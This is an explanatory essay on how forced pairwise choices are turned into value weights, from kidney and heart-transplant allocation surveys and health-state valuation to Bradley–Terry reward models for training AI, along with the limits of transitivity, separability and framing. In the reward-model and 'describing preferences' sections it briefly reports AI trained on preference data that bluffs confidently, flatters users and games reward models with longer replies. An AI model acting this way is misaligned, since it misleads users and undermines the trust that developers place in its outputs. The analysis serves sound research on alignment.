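# What forced choices can and cannot reveal about the values an AI should learn

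## How forced choices are turned into value weights

A forced choice is a question that offers two options and no way to answer "equal", "neither" or "I cannot decide". To measure how much people care about different considerations, researchers often ask them a long series of these questions and infer a value weight for each consideration from the answers. A value weight is the amount that one unit of a consideration adds to an option's worth. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have used this technique for decades. AI developers adopted it because they want systems to act on human values, and nobody knows how to write those values down in a form a computer could apply.

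Two fields rely heavily on forced choices. Health-state valuation measures how good or bad people think different states of health are, so that public bodies can compare treatments with different effects. In the training of AI on human feedback, people compare two outputs of a model, and the developer uses their choices to train the model towards the kind of output they prefer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call pairwise comparisons a standard tool for learning how people want automated decisions to be made, and list uses including kidney allocation, food-bank deliveries and chatbot replies. Health-state valuation is the older field, and its numbers have been disputed more because they help decide which treatments are funded.

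### Why not ask for numbers?

Comparisons need no shared scale, because a harsh rater and a generous one can both say which of two options is better. It would be simpler to ask people how much a year on a waiting list matters, on a scale from 0 to 100, but hardly anyone has such a number ready, and two people who do may mean different things by it. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that raters need careful training before a scale means anything, and that even then the scale varies between people, and within one person from day to day.

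*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports an experiment comparing numerical answers with pairwise comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, such as judging the areas of circles, the experimenters recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each to give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. For the circles, 17% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 6% of the direct ones. Direct comparison had less error in six of the seven tasks and was faster in all of them (a median of 98 seconds against 181 for the circles).

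This is decent evidence, though better for perception than for values. Five of the tasks had a right answer. The two closest to a question about what matters, rating advertising tag-lines and rating the relevance of search results, had none, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. The gap on these two was small. Comparisons had slightly more error than numbers on the tag-lines (44% against 42%) and slightly less on the search results (31% against 35%). A comparison also carries less information than a number, because it shows which option is better but not by how much. Estimating the size of the difference takes many comparisons and a model of how people choose.

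### From attributes to weights

For example, researchers have used forced choices to study kidney allocation. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a survey in which 289 people imagined they had one kidney to give and chose between two fictional patients at a time, who differed in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis and in their other health problems.

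Someone must first choose the attributes (the features on which options differ) and the levels (the amounts of each feature that an option can have). In the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), many participants named life expectancy after the transplant and the number of dependents as relevant, and time on the waiting list also came up. They disagreed about what the features meant. Many used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, while others worried that counting age at all would be discrimination. A survey that showed only age would combine both attitudes in a single weight.

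Designers next choose which pairs of patients to show. Six attributes at four levels each give 4,096 possible patients and more than eight million possible pairs, so designers pick a small subset. They try to make the attributes vary independently, because if every patient with a long wait also had children, no analysis could tell which of the two had influenced people's choices. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents survey software that allows at most six attributes with four levels each, because respondents tire sharply beyond six attributes.

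Then people answer, and the analyst fits a model to the answers. The usual choice is a random utility model, which assumes that each option has a fixed score and that choices follow the scores plus random error. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

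Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A, that is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal s(A) − s(B). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. To get from scores to value weights the analyst adds a second assumption, that the score is a weighted sum of the attributes:

$$s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

An invented example, with invented weights, has three attributes: the life years a patient would gain from the kidney, the years the patient has waited, and the number of dependents.

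| | Life years gained | Years waiting | Dependents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per unit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| Patient A | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Patient B | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |

B scores 0.2 points higher than A, so the formula predicts that respondents choose A about 45% of the time. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their attributes. One year of waiting is worth two life years (0.20 against 0.10), and one dependent is worth three life years.

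In practice, an analyst starts with the answers and has to work out the weights. Suppose respondents see three pairs of patients. In the first, the patients are identical except that one has a dependent, and 57% choose that patient. The log-odds of 57% are about 0.30, so that is the weight of a dependent. In the second, one patient would gain two more life years and the other has waited a year longer. Respondents split evenly, so a year of waiting weighs as much as two life years. The third pair is A against B. A has seven more life years, three fewer years of waiting and one fewer dependent, and 45% choose A, for log-odds of about −0.20. If *w* is the weight of a life year, then 7*w* − 3(2*w*) − 0.30 = −0.20, so *w* is 0.10. The weights are therefore 0.10 for a life year, 0.20 for a year of waiting and 0.30 for a dependent.

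Real answers are never this consistent, so the analyst looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Even unlimited data would leave some things undetermined, such as the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

A hospital could use the fitted weights to score every patient on the waiting list and offer the next kidney to the patient with the highest score. It would then be applying the weights to thousands of pairs of patients that no respondent ever saw, which is why the method is attractive but also where most of the risk lies.

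### How health-state valuation does it

The main tool for valuing health states in Britain is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which people describe their own health in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As Cooper explains in *Better data for better decisions*, the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five levels in each area, from no problems to extreme problems. That makes 3,125 possible health states. A value set is a table that assigns each state a number, with full health at 1, dead at 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead below 0.

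These values are used to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by the value of the health they are lived in. Four years at 0.8 come to 3.2 QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings to show a committee what one more QALY would cost.

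Researchers find the values in several ways. In a time trade-off (TTO), an interviewer offers a choice between, say, ten years in poor health and a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the respondent values the poor state at 0.7. The TTO is not strictly a forced choice, because its series of choices ends in a tie. The standard gamble uses risk in place of time. The respondent chooses between living in the poor state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with some probability and otherwise kills. The value of the state is the probability of full health at which the two options seem equally good.

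On a rating scale, respondents mark a point on a line between the worst and best health imaginable, without giving anything up. In its manuals, NICE asks for a choice-based method, which excludes the rating scale.

A discrete choice experiment (DCE) is the method most like the kidney survey. Respondents choose repeatedly between options described by attributes, here two states of health, and the analyst uses a random utility model to estimate weights from the choices. *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counted 1,562 papers that used or discussed the method in health care up to December 2020, a number that had grown almost exponentially. According to the paper, DCEs are less mentally demanding and have less measurement error than methods that ask for a quantity, but researchers can rarely check the answers against real decisions because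 data on those are usually missing. Different methods also sometimes give different values for the same state.

A 2026 update in the UK showed how much these weights can affect estimates of a medicine's cost-effectiveness. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports values from 1,200 TTO interviews with a representative sample of British adults. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model supplied the values of the rest. The new value set gives relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the old one, whose data date from the early 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that researchers recalculated 39 past funding decisions with the new values. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that did not lengthen life,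 but that figure rests on only 11 estimates, and most of those had QALY gains that were already very small under the old values. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

The questionnaire and the methods of interviewing and modelling all changed between the two studies, so the comparison cannot show how much of the shift, if any, reflects a change in what the British care about.

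### How a reward model does it

In AI training, the counterpart of the value set is the reward model, which scores an AI's outputs so that the AI can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate replies, score these with the reward model and adjust the language model towards the replies that score well, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

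Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, the reply that a person preferred and the reply that the person rejected. The reward model reads the prompt with one of the replies and puts out a single number, *r*. Training minimises the following loss over all the pairs:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made, calculated with the same equation as in the kidney survey. If the model scores the preferred reply 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5, it assigns that choice a probability of 38% and the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to close the gap and then reverse it. Once the preferred reply is half a point ahead, the probability is 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on reward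 differences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as the binary logit model that economists already use to study choice.

Kidney surveys and reward models differ in what goes into the score. The designer of a kidney survey names the attributes, so anyone can see afterwards how much weight a year of waiting gets. A reward model takes raw text and finds its own features, so there is no such list of weights to inspect. *RubricBench* (2026) calls these scores opaque and notes that a language model in training can exploit accidental patterns in them, for instance by writing longer replies that are no better. Developers have since moved towards language models that explain their verdicts and towards rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores replies on each rubric item and fits a linear model to rankings of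 the replies, using an extension of Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The rubric items then serve the same purpose as the attributes in the kidney survey.

Human comparisons are now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial learning from text. Lambert's book lists them alongside worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons are used mainly where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that people find hard to spell out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the lasting use of pairs to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice. These are reasons of convenience, and they don't show that people's values have the form that the model assumes.

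### Three properties the weights need

The procedure always returns numbers, whatever the answers were like. Whether the numbers mean anything depends on three properties of the choices behind them.

One requirement is that a person's weights stay the same over time, so that asking again next month would give the same result. Some answers can change even if the weights don't, because the model treats choices as probabilistic. If each respondent had a 45% chance of choosing A, about half of them would switch when they saw the pair a second time. A single round of answers cannot distinguish this from a case where 45% of people always choose A and the rest never do, in which nobody would switch. The requirement fails if the weights themselves shift, or if people waver so much that they have few stable preferences to measure. A trainer would then have fitted the AI to how people happened to feel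 on the day they were asked. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes experiments that repeated the same pairs of kidney patients across sessions, out of concern that tools built on unstable answers would depart from the values of the people they were meant to serve.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Scores guarantee this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) therefore lists transitive preferences among the restrictions that the Bradley–Terry assumption puts on AI training. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their preferences, so training has no correct scores to approximate. The software still produces scores, without any warning. Suppose that 60% choose A over B, 60% choose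 B over C and 60% choose C over A, with equally many answers for each pair. The best-fitting model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, just as it would if people were indifferent.

Independence of context means that the weights stay the same regardless of the wording, the order of the questions, the other options shown, or what happens in other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models such as Bradley–Terry describe exactly those people who judge each case independently of the others and can always decide when considerations conflict. Without independence of context, a trainer cannot apply the survey's weights elsewhere. An exchange rate of two life years per year of waiting would hold only for that questionnaire, and an AI would have no sound basis for applying it to real waiting lists.

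Each of the three can fail partially. Weights that drift a little may still be good enough to choose between treatments that differ a lot, but useless for close calls. Whether the weights are usable depends on how large the failures are compared with the differences between the options.

### Describing preferences and acting on them

Even if all three properties hold and the weights perfectly describe what people prefer, whether an AI should act on them is a separate question.

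People can prefer things for bad reasons, or prefer what is bad for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a rater who rewards a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model that learns this habit predicts the rater's choices accurately, but the AI trained on it will bluff. *From Constitutions to Control* makes a similar point about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models trained on preference data can reward sycophancy, so closer agreement with those models need not mean better alignment. In the kidney case, a survey might accurately find that the public puts 30-year-olds ahead of 70-year-olds. Some of the people interviewed about kidney allocation would regard that preference as a prejudice to guard against, and surveying more people would not resolve their objection.

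*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference. If half the respondents care only about life years and half only about waiting time, the pooled weights describe a person who cares moderately about both, and who may not exist. Giving each half equal influence may be fair, but it is an implicit decision about fairness.

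Health policy at least partly separates describing what the public values from deciding how to act on it. The value set summarises what the public said in interviews. NICE then applies its own rule, multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe enough, and its committees can depart from the standard method when they have grounds to. Someone chose those multipliers rather than deriving them from the interviews, so critics know whom to argue with. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, sets out a standard recipe for AI in which the score that summarises people's choices is also the objective the AI learns to pursue. Any correction has to come from elsewhere in the training, and a developer who wants one must first notice that the score has both roles.

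## Choosing what people compare: cases, rules or outcomes

The kidney survey showed people one pair of patients at a time, but a hospital needs a rule that covers every patient. A survey designer could ask people about cases (should this kidney go to patient A or patient B?), rules (should kidneys go to the people who have waited longest, or to those who would gain the most years of life?) or outcomes (which of two transplant systems is better, given how many lives each saves and whose?).

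Answers to one kind of question may not show how people would answer the other kinds, however many people respond. A single decision can't show whether a hospital treats men and women alike, so a survey about single decisions can't easily measure how much people care about equal treatment.

### What answers about single cases can miss

Flanigan and Si work out this problem formally. They define a decision rule *F* as a function that picks an option in every possible case, and they suppose that a person has several priorities, each of which ranks whole rules. To see what a priority implies for one case *x*, they hold the rest of the rule fixed and change only the decision in that case:

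$$\text{gain from choosing A} = u(F_{x \to A}) - u(F_{x \to B})$$

Here *u* is the value of a rule according to that priority. If the priority is to save as many people as possible, the gain is the same whatever the rule decides in other cases. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable. A priority is inseparable if whether it favours A or B depends on what the rule decides in other cases.

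Several ordinary ideas of fairness can't be assessed one case at a time. Proportionality requires that each group receive a certain share of the benefits or harms. Egalitarianism, as Flanigan and Si define it, means judging a rule by how much the worst-off person receives in the long run. Equal treatment requires the same decision in cases that differ only in something like a patient's sex or race.

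Two people can give identical answers but want different rules. In an invented example, a charity makes two equally useful deliveries a week, on Monday and Thursday, and can send each to a food bank in the north of the city or one in the south. Ana thinks the north needs food more, and values a rule by the share of deliveries that go there. Ben gives that share a weight of 0.2 and equality a weight of 0.8. Equality counts as 1 if each food bank gets a delivery and 0 if one gets both.

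| Monday's delivery | Thursday's delivery | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| North | South | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| South | North | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| South | South | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A survey asks Ana and Ben where Monday's delivery should go. For Ana, choosing the north adds 0.5 whatever happens on Thursday. For Ben, choosing the north raises the value from 0 to 0.9 if Thursday's delivery goes south, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2 if Thursday's goes north too. Ben doesn't know which will happen, so he averages a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 0.7, gets a gain of 0.1, and chooses the north. The same reasoning leads him to choose the north for Thursday.

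Ana and Ben have answered every possible question alike. An analyst who fits a score to each delivery will conclude that both want everything to go north, which is right for Ana but nearly the worst rule for Ben. Random error would not reveal Ben's different values either. He would waver more than Ana, because his lead for the north is 0.1 and hers is 0.5, but the analyst would interpret this as a weak preference for the north. Equality adds 0.8 in one scenario and subtracts 0.8 in the other, so it cancels out of his answers.

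Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this. They call a priority perfectly inseparable if, for every pair of options, it favours A under half of the possible ways of deciding the other cases and favours B by exactly the same amount under the other half. Removing such a priority and scaling up the remaining weights in proportion changes only the apparent amount of random error in a person's answers. Software that assumes separability can therefore fit the answers perfectly while missing the priority, even with unlimited answers to every possible question. Even an analyst who knows that the priority may be there cannot work out its weight from the same answers, because it could be anything from 0 to just under 1.

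The proof assumes that people always decide (a later section covers people who can't). It also assumes that, within each priority, they consider all the ways the other cases might go, without treating any as special, before they combine their priorities. Finally, adding the inseparable priority must leave the trade-offs among the others unchanged.

The assumption that no background is special is the easiest to doubt. A real Ben might assume that the other deliveries will follow current practice, or he might remember that he has just sent Monday's food north and send Thursday's south. His concern for equality would then affect his answers, but the analyst would see only that they depended on the order of the questions. A model that scores each delivery separately cannot represent that dependence.

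Exact cancellation is also a special case. Flanigan and Si show that with three or more recipients, egalitarianism is still inseparable for every pair, under mild conditions, but it may leave some trace in the answers. That trace can mislead. Suppose someone wants 55% of the food to go north and 45% south, and judges a rule by the sum of its squared misses from those shares. With two deliveries, sending Monday's delivery north reduces this sum by 0.6 if Thursday's goes south and increases it by 0.4 if Thursday's goes north. North is better on average, so this person always chooses it, and the fitted rule sends all the food north. Such priorities can also produce cycles of preference that no set of scores can match, so some of the apparent inconsistency in survey data may come from asking people about individual cases when they care about the overall rule.

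The problem is not limited to decisions about food or kidneys. Flanigan and Si say their results also apply to training language models. A rater who compares two replies about one politician cannot ask that the chatbot be equally hard on that politician's rival.

The proof shows only that this could happen. Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution and fair procedure, but they do not measure how often real surveys miss these concerns. The problem hardly arises in a survey about which of two circles is larger, but it is serious when the results are meant to be used to run a hospital's waiting list, because people who object to an allocation system often object to its overall pattern.

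### Asking about the rule

Asking people to compare rules directly is impractical, because even 20 cases with two options each allow more than a million rules. Surveys can ask about the factors in a rule instead. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American transplant network did this for its new system of allocating organs, which now covers lungs and may be extended to hearts. Anyone could take part, and participants judged which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more in ranking patients if all else were equal.

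Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list may not know how much weight to give distance to achieve that. Transplant experts use computer simulations to find out, but survey respondents can only guess. The objection also applies to comparisons of patients, because the respondent is still choosing what the system should do rather than what it should achieve.

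Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words how the rule should and should not behave. A computer would turn each stated priority into a formula and then use comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not tried this with real respondents. The translation is a weak point because "Save the most people" could mean that a rule should do so as often as possible, or that it fails if it ever does otherwise. Even after someone had stated a perfectly inseparable priority, comparisons of single cases would not reveal its weight, so the survey would still need another type of question.

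### Asking about outcomes: the heart-transplant study

Outcomes are a natural thing to have people compare, because a total already combines all the cases. Zilberstein and colleagues did this for heart transplants in the United States, from the first question to a working allocation policy. Their study is the best evidence so far that comparisons can yield usable weights. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary transplant systems on six results. The table shows one of the pairs and the average weights the study found.

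| Outcome | System A | System B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
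| Miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. System B would have 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, 95 fewer transplants overall and 55 fewer for patients from poor communities. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call", so these were not strictly forced choices.

As in the kidney model, the score is a weighted sum. The program first rescales each outcome to run from 0 to 1. One-year survival, for example, runs from 50% to 100%, so B's lead of about 14 percentage points becomes 0.28. The average weight on survival is also 0.28, so multiplying the two puts B ahead by about 0.08. The other five differences nearly cancel out, so B wins by about that much at the average weights.

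#### Choosing the next pair

The program chooses each pair based on the respondent's earlier answers. In an example with only two outcomes, survival has weight *w* and life years has weight 1 − *w*. If one system is 0.2 better on survival and the other is 0.2 better on life years, a respondent who chooses the first must have *w* above 0.5. In the next pair, one system is 0.1 better on survival and the other is 0.3 better on life years. These systems are equally good at *w* = 0.75, so either answer halves the remaining range.

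With six outcomes, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. The program chooses each of the first 30 questions to cut the remaining region through the middle. For some respondents, this narrows the weights enough. If the region is still too large, a second stage takes millions of candidate sets of weights, has the respondent rank a small random sample through further comparisons, and discards every candidate inconsistent with that ranking. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the procedure gets within a chosen distance of the true weights if the person answers without error and uses a weighted sum.

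They have a practical reason for assuming a weighted sum. If people's preferences could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people could take more questions than anyone could answer, because the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

#### How well the weights predicted choices

Twenty-six members of academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 pairs each, with an average of 39.8. The study excluded another 22, who quit after about eight pairs on average. Those who finished are a small and unusual group, which may overrepresent people who find it easy to weigh deaths against miles.

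Each person then answered ten more randomly chosen pairs, which the program had not used to estimate the weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% after excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". Guessing would predict half of the remaining answers correctly. Many of the wrong predictions were near-ties. If a prediction also counts as correct when the model scores the rejected system at most 0.1 higher than the chosen one, accuracy without the "too close to call" answers rises to 93.6%, though such a generous margin would raise any model's accuracy.

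Zilberstein and colleagues also checked whether a weighted sum was too crude. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. The experimenters gave these respondents' earlier answers and explanations to three language models, which had to predict the same held-out answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% correctly, and up to 79.2% when they also received the fitted weights. The weighted sum alone predicted 82.3% correctly.

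This is encouraging for simple weights, but the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, from thirteen people who each compared ten pairs. Two of the three language models, GPT-5.4 mini and a seven-billion-parameter model from Mistral, were also small. Written explanations did not help these models beat a weighted sum, but the result is too weak to show that people's values are weighted sums.

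#### From weights to a policy

The study averaged the 26 sets of weights, although people differed a good deal. The weight on survival, for instance, had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A computer then worked out which patients should have received each heart from January to March 2019, with advance knowledge of who would arrive and when. A neural network learned to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. Zilberstein and colleagues tested it in a simulation built on real records from April to December 2019.

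On the averaged weights, the new policy scored 0.441, which is 95% of the 0.466 scored by the best possible allocation with perfect foresight. Current American policy scored 0.308, or 66% of that optimum. The new policy raised the transplant rate for patients from poor communities from 58.8% to 66.2% and the predicted life years gained per heart from 4.5 to 10.1, but it also increased the average distance hearts had to travel from 610 to 731 miles.

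These ratios measure how well a policy fits the weights the survey produced, not whether those weights are right. If the survey had asked a misleading question or the wrong people, the computer could have optimised a policy for the resulting weights just as successfully. The ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every score would not change any decision, but it would raise current policy from 0.66 of the optimum to 0.84.

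The survey accounts for little of the improvement. A policy that ignores the other five outcomes and gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reached 0.92. On the study's scales, about nine-tenths of the gain over current policy comes from life years. The survey's weights mainly improved fairness. The policy based only on life years gave transplants to 60.8% of patients from poor communities, compared with 66.2% under the new policy.

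Asking about outcomes solves part of the problem that Flanigan and Si describe. The transplant rate for poor patients depends on all the decisions together, so a respondent who cares about that rate can show it when comparing outcomes. But a weighted sum treats every extra percentage point as equally good, even after a group has received its fair share. The list of outcomes also omits equal treatment, so two systems with the same six totals get the same score even if one discriminates between otherwise identical patients. Someone still has to choose which outcomes respondents see, just as the designer of the kidney survey had to choose the attributes.

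### Asking about one's own life, other people's health or public priorities

Researchers can ask different questions about the same options. To find out how bad blindness is, for example, they could ask how many years of life someone would give up to avoid going blind, whether a blind person is less healthy than a person with chronic back pain, or whether a health service should pay for eye surgery before back surgery. Someone could reasonably treat blindness as very bad in answering one question and as much less bad in answering another.

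The British EQ-5D value set comes from the personal kind of question, though it helps decide which treatments other people get. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, points out that this can conflict with what the public wants when asked about priorities for society. The new value set gives most health states higher values than the old one. Suppose a state's value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An extra year of life in that state now adds 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.5, while a treatment that raises a patient from that state to 0.9 adds only 0.2 a year instead of 0.4. The change therefore tends to favour treatments that extend life, including some for dying cancer patients.

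Yet when researchers ask how a health service should care for people near the end of life, many respondents put improving the quality of life ahead of extending it. OHE does not regard this as a contradiction, and it need not be one. A person can want every possible month for themselves and still think public money would do more good elsewhere. These are answers to different questions, so a government has to decide which question it wants answered before it commissions a survey.

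#### Which of two people is healthier?

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, has used a third question: which of two imaginary people is healthier? The study needs a disability weight for every condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death (QALY values run the other way). Its earlier weights came from a small group of health professionals, partly through questions about how to divide resources between patients. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced these with weights based on forced choices by the general public, who compared short descriptions of the two people.

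The study had 13,902 respondents in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 more on the web. The researchers used a random utility model to estimate scores for 220 states of health from the respondents' 379,492 comparisons. Comparisons of two living people cannot show how bad a condition is relative to death, so some of the web respondents also compared programmes that saved lives with programmes that prevented illness. The researchers used those answers to fit the scores to the 0–1 scale.

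Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes overall. They argue that health has a special status in law and public policy, and that judgements about it should vary less between societies than judgements about welfare. The same injury may ruin someone in a country without disability insurance but only inconvenience someone in a country with it, though both have lost the same amount of health.

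The new weights were often very different from the old ones. Infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01 and blindness from 0.60 to 0.20. At the new weight for primary infertility, 0.011, about 90 years of infertility count as much as one lost year of life. The respondents and the descriptions had changed along with the question, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking who is healthier, but Salomon and colleagues think the new question may partly explain the fall for blindness. The question could plausibly have this effect, because many people would call an infertile woman perfectly healthy and still think she had suffered a great loss. A weight of 0.01 may be accurate as a measure of health, but it could be badly wrong as a guide to how much a country should spend on fertility treatment.

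Critics doubt that the survey works even as a measure of health. They say "health" has no single clear meaning that would let a person rank blindness, depression and a broken hip. In everyday speech, someone who has lost a leg may be in excellent health while someone with a fever is ill. If respondents used the word this way, disabilities would look milder than illnesses because of vocabulary. The critics also say that the descriptions were uneven, that nobody had validated the conversion of choices into numbers on a 0–1 scale, and that the study overstated how far countries agree.

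Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, largely accepted the point about the descriptions. They revised 30 of them and ran new surveys with 30,660 people in four European countries. The original description of complete hearing loss had left out its psychological effects. When the researchers added social isolation, the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence.

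The new surveys kept the question about who is healthier, so the objection to the word "health" still applies. The hearing result arguably strengthens it, because isolation is at least as much a loss of welfare as a loss of health, and mentioning it once multiplied the weight by more than six. The line between health and welfare that the question was meant to draw therefore depends heavily on what the descriptions include. The questions about health programmes did not produce valid answers in the European surveys either, and the researchers went back to the 2010 answers to set the scale.

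The surveys give partial evidence that people in different countries agree. In the 2012 study, the scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which analyses the European surveys separately, found that 82% of its weights fell within the uncertainty ranges of the earlier ones, though many of those ranges are wide (0.13 to 0.27 for blindness). But a correlation shows only that the scores rise and fall together. The household surveys did not include the questions about health programmes, so they cannot show whether people in Tanzania and the United States would trade illness against death at the same rate.

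Two sets of disability weights can be highly correlated and still imply very different trade-offs. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, the weights from a Korean survey's paired comparisons correlated at about 0.80 with the global weights, yet 46% of the global weights lie below 0.1 and none of the Korean ones do. Under the global weights, 200 years of mild anaemia count as much as one lost year of life, whereas ten years are enough under the Korean weights. This gap may come from how each study fitted its scores to the 0–1 scale rather than from any difference in what Koreans think.

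## How wording, order, starting points and context change the answers

After settling what people will compare, a designer must still decide whether to give a treatment's survival rate or its death rate, which attribute to list first, and which pair to show first. If people's weights are independent of context, these decisions shouldn't change their choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this requirement invariance. It means that if people would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, they should make the same choice under both. Most theories of choice assume invariance without stating it.

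People's answers often change with how a choice is presented, but the effects vary. Some changes in presentation reverse the majority's choice. Others have effects that are hard to detect in a survey of a thousand people, and some raise or lower every value together without changing how the options rank.

### Describing the same facts in different words

The best-known medical example is a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had the disease. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 would survive, and others how many would die.

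| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, one year, five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, one year, five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

The two rows contain the same information, but Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of respondents chose radiation when they read the survival figures and 44% when they read the deaths, with physicians no less affected than patients. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. Respondents were choosing between two options, so a forced choice does not prevent this effect.

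Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suggest a more mundane explanation, that many people misread the death figures. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 during treatment, but a reader could easily add 10, 32 and 66 and conclude that surgery kills 108 patients out of 100. The same mistaken sum gives 101 for radiation, so radiation looks better in the long run when it is worse. Readers are unlikely to add up the figures in the survival version.

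They tested this on 180 Italian students by rewriting the figures so that each number counted only new deaths ("22 more", then "34 more"). The table shows the share who chose surgery.

| | Survival figures | Death figures |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals, as in 1982 | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Rewritten figures | 73.3% | 71.1% |

With the rewritten figures, the effect almost disappeared. In a further experiment, which used only death figures, about half of those who saw running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who saw separate counts. Radiation has worse long-term results, but 45% of the people who chose it after seeing running totals gave those results as their reason.

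This is good evidence that misreading accounts for much of the gap in these experiments, but wording may still affect choices once people understand the numbers. Only 90 students saw the rewritten figures, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 points in one direction to 21 in the other. Macchi and Zulato put the original gap at 17 points (75% versus 58% choosing surgery), less than the 26 that Tversky and Kahneman report, and their experiment could have missed a 17-point effect.

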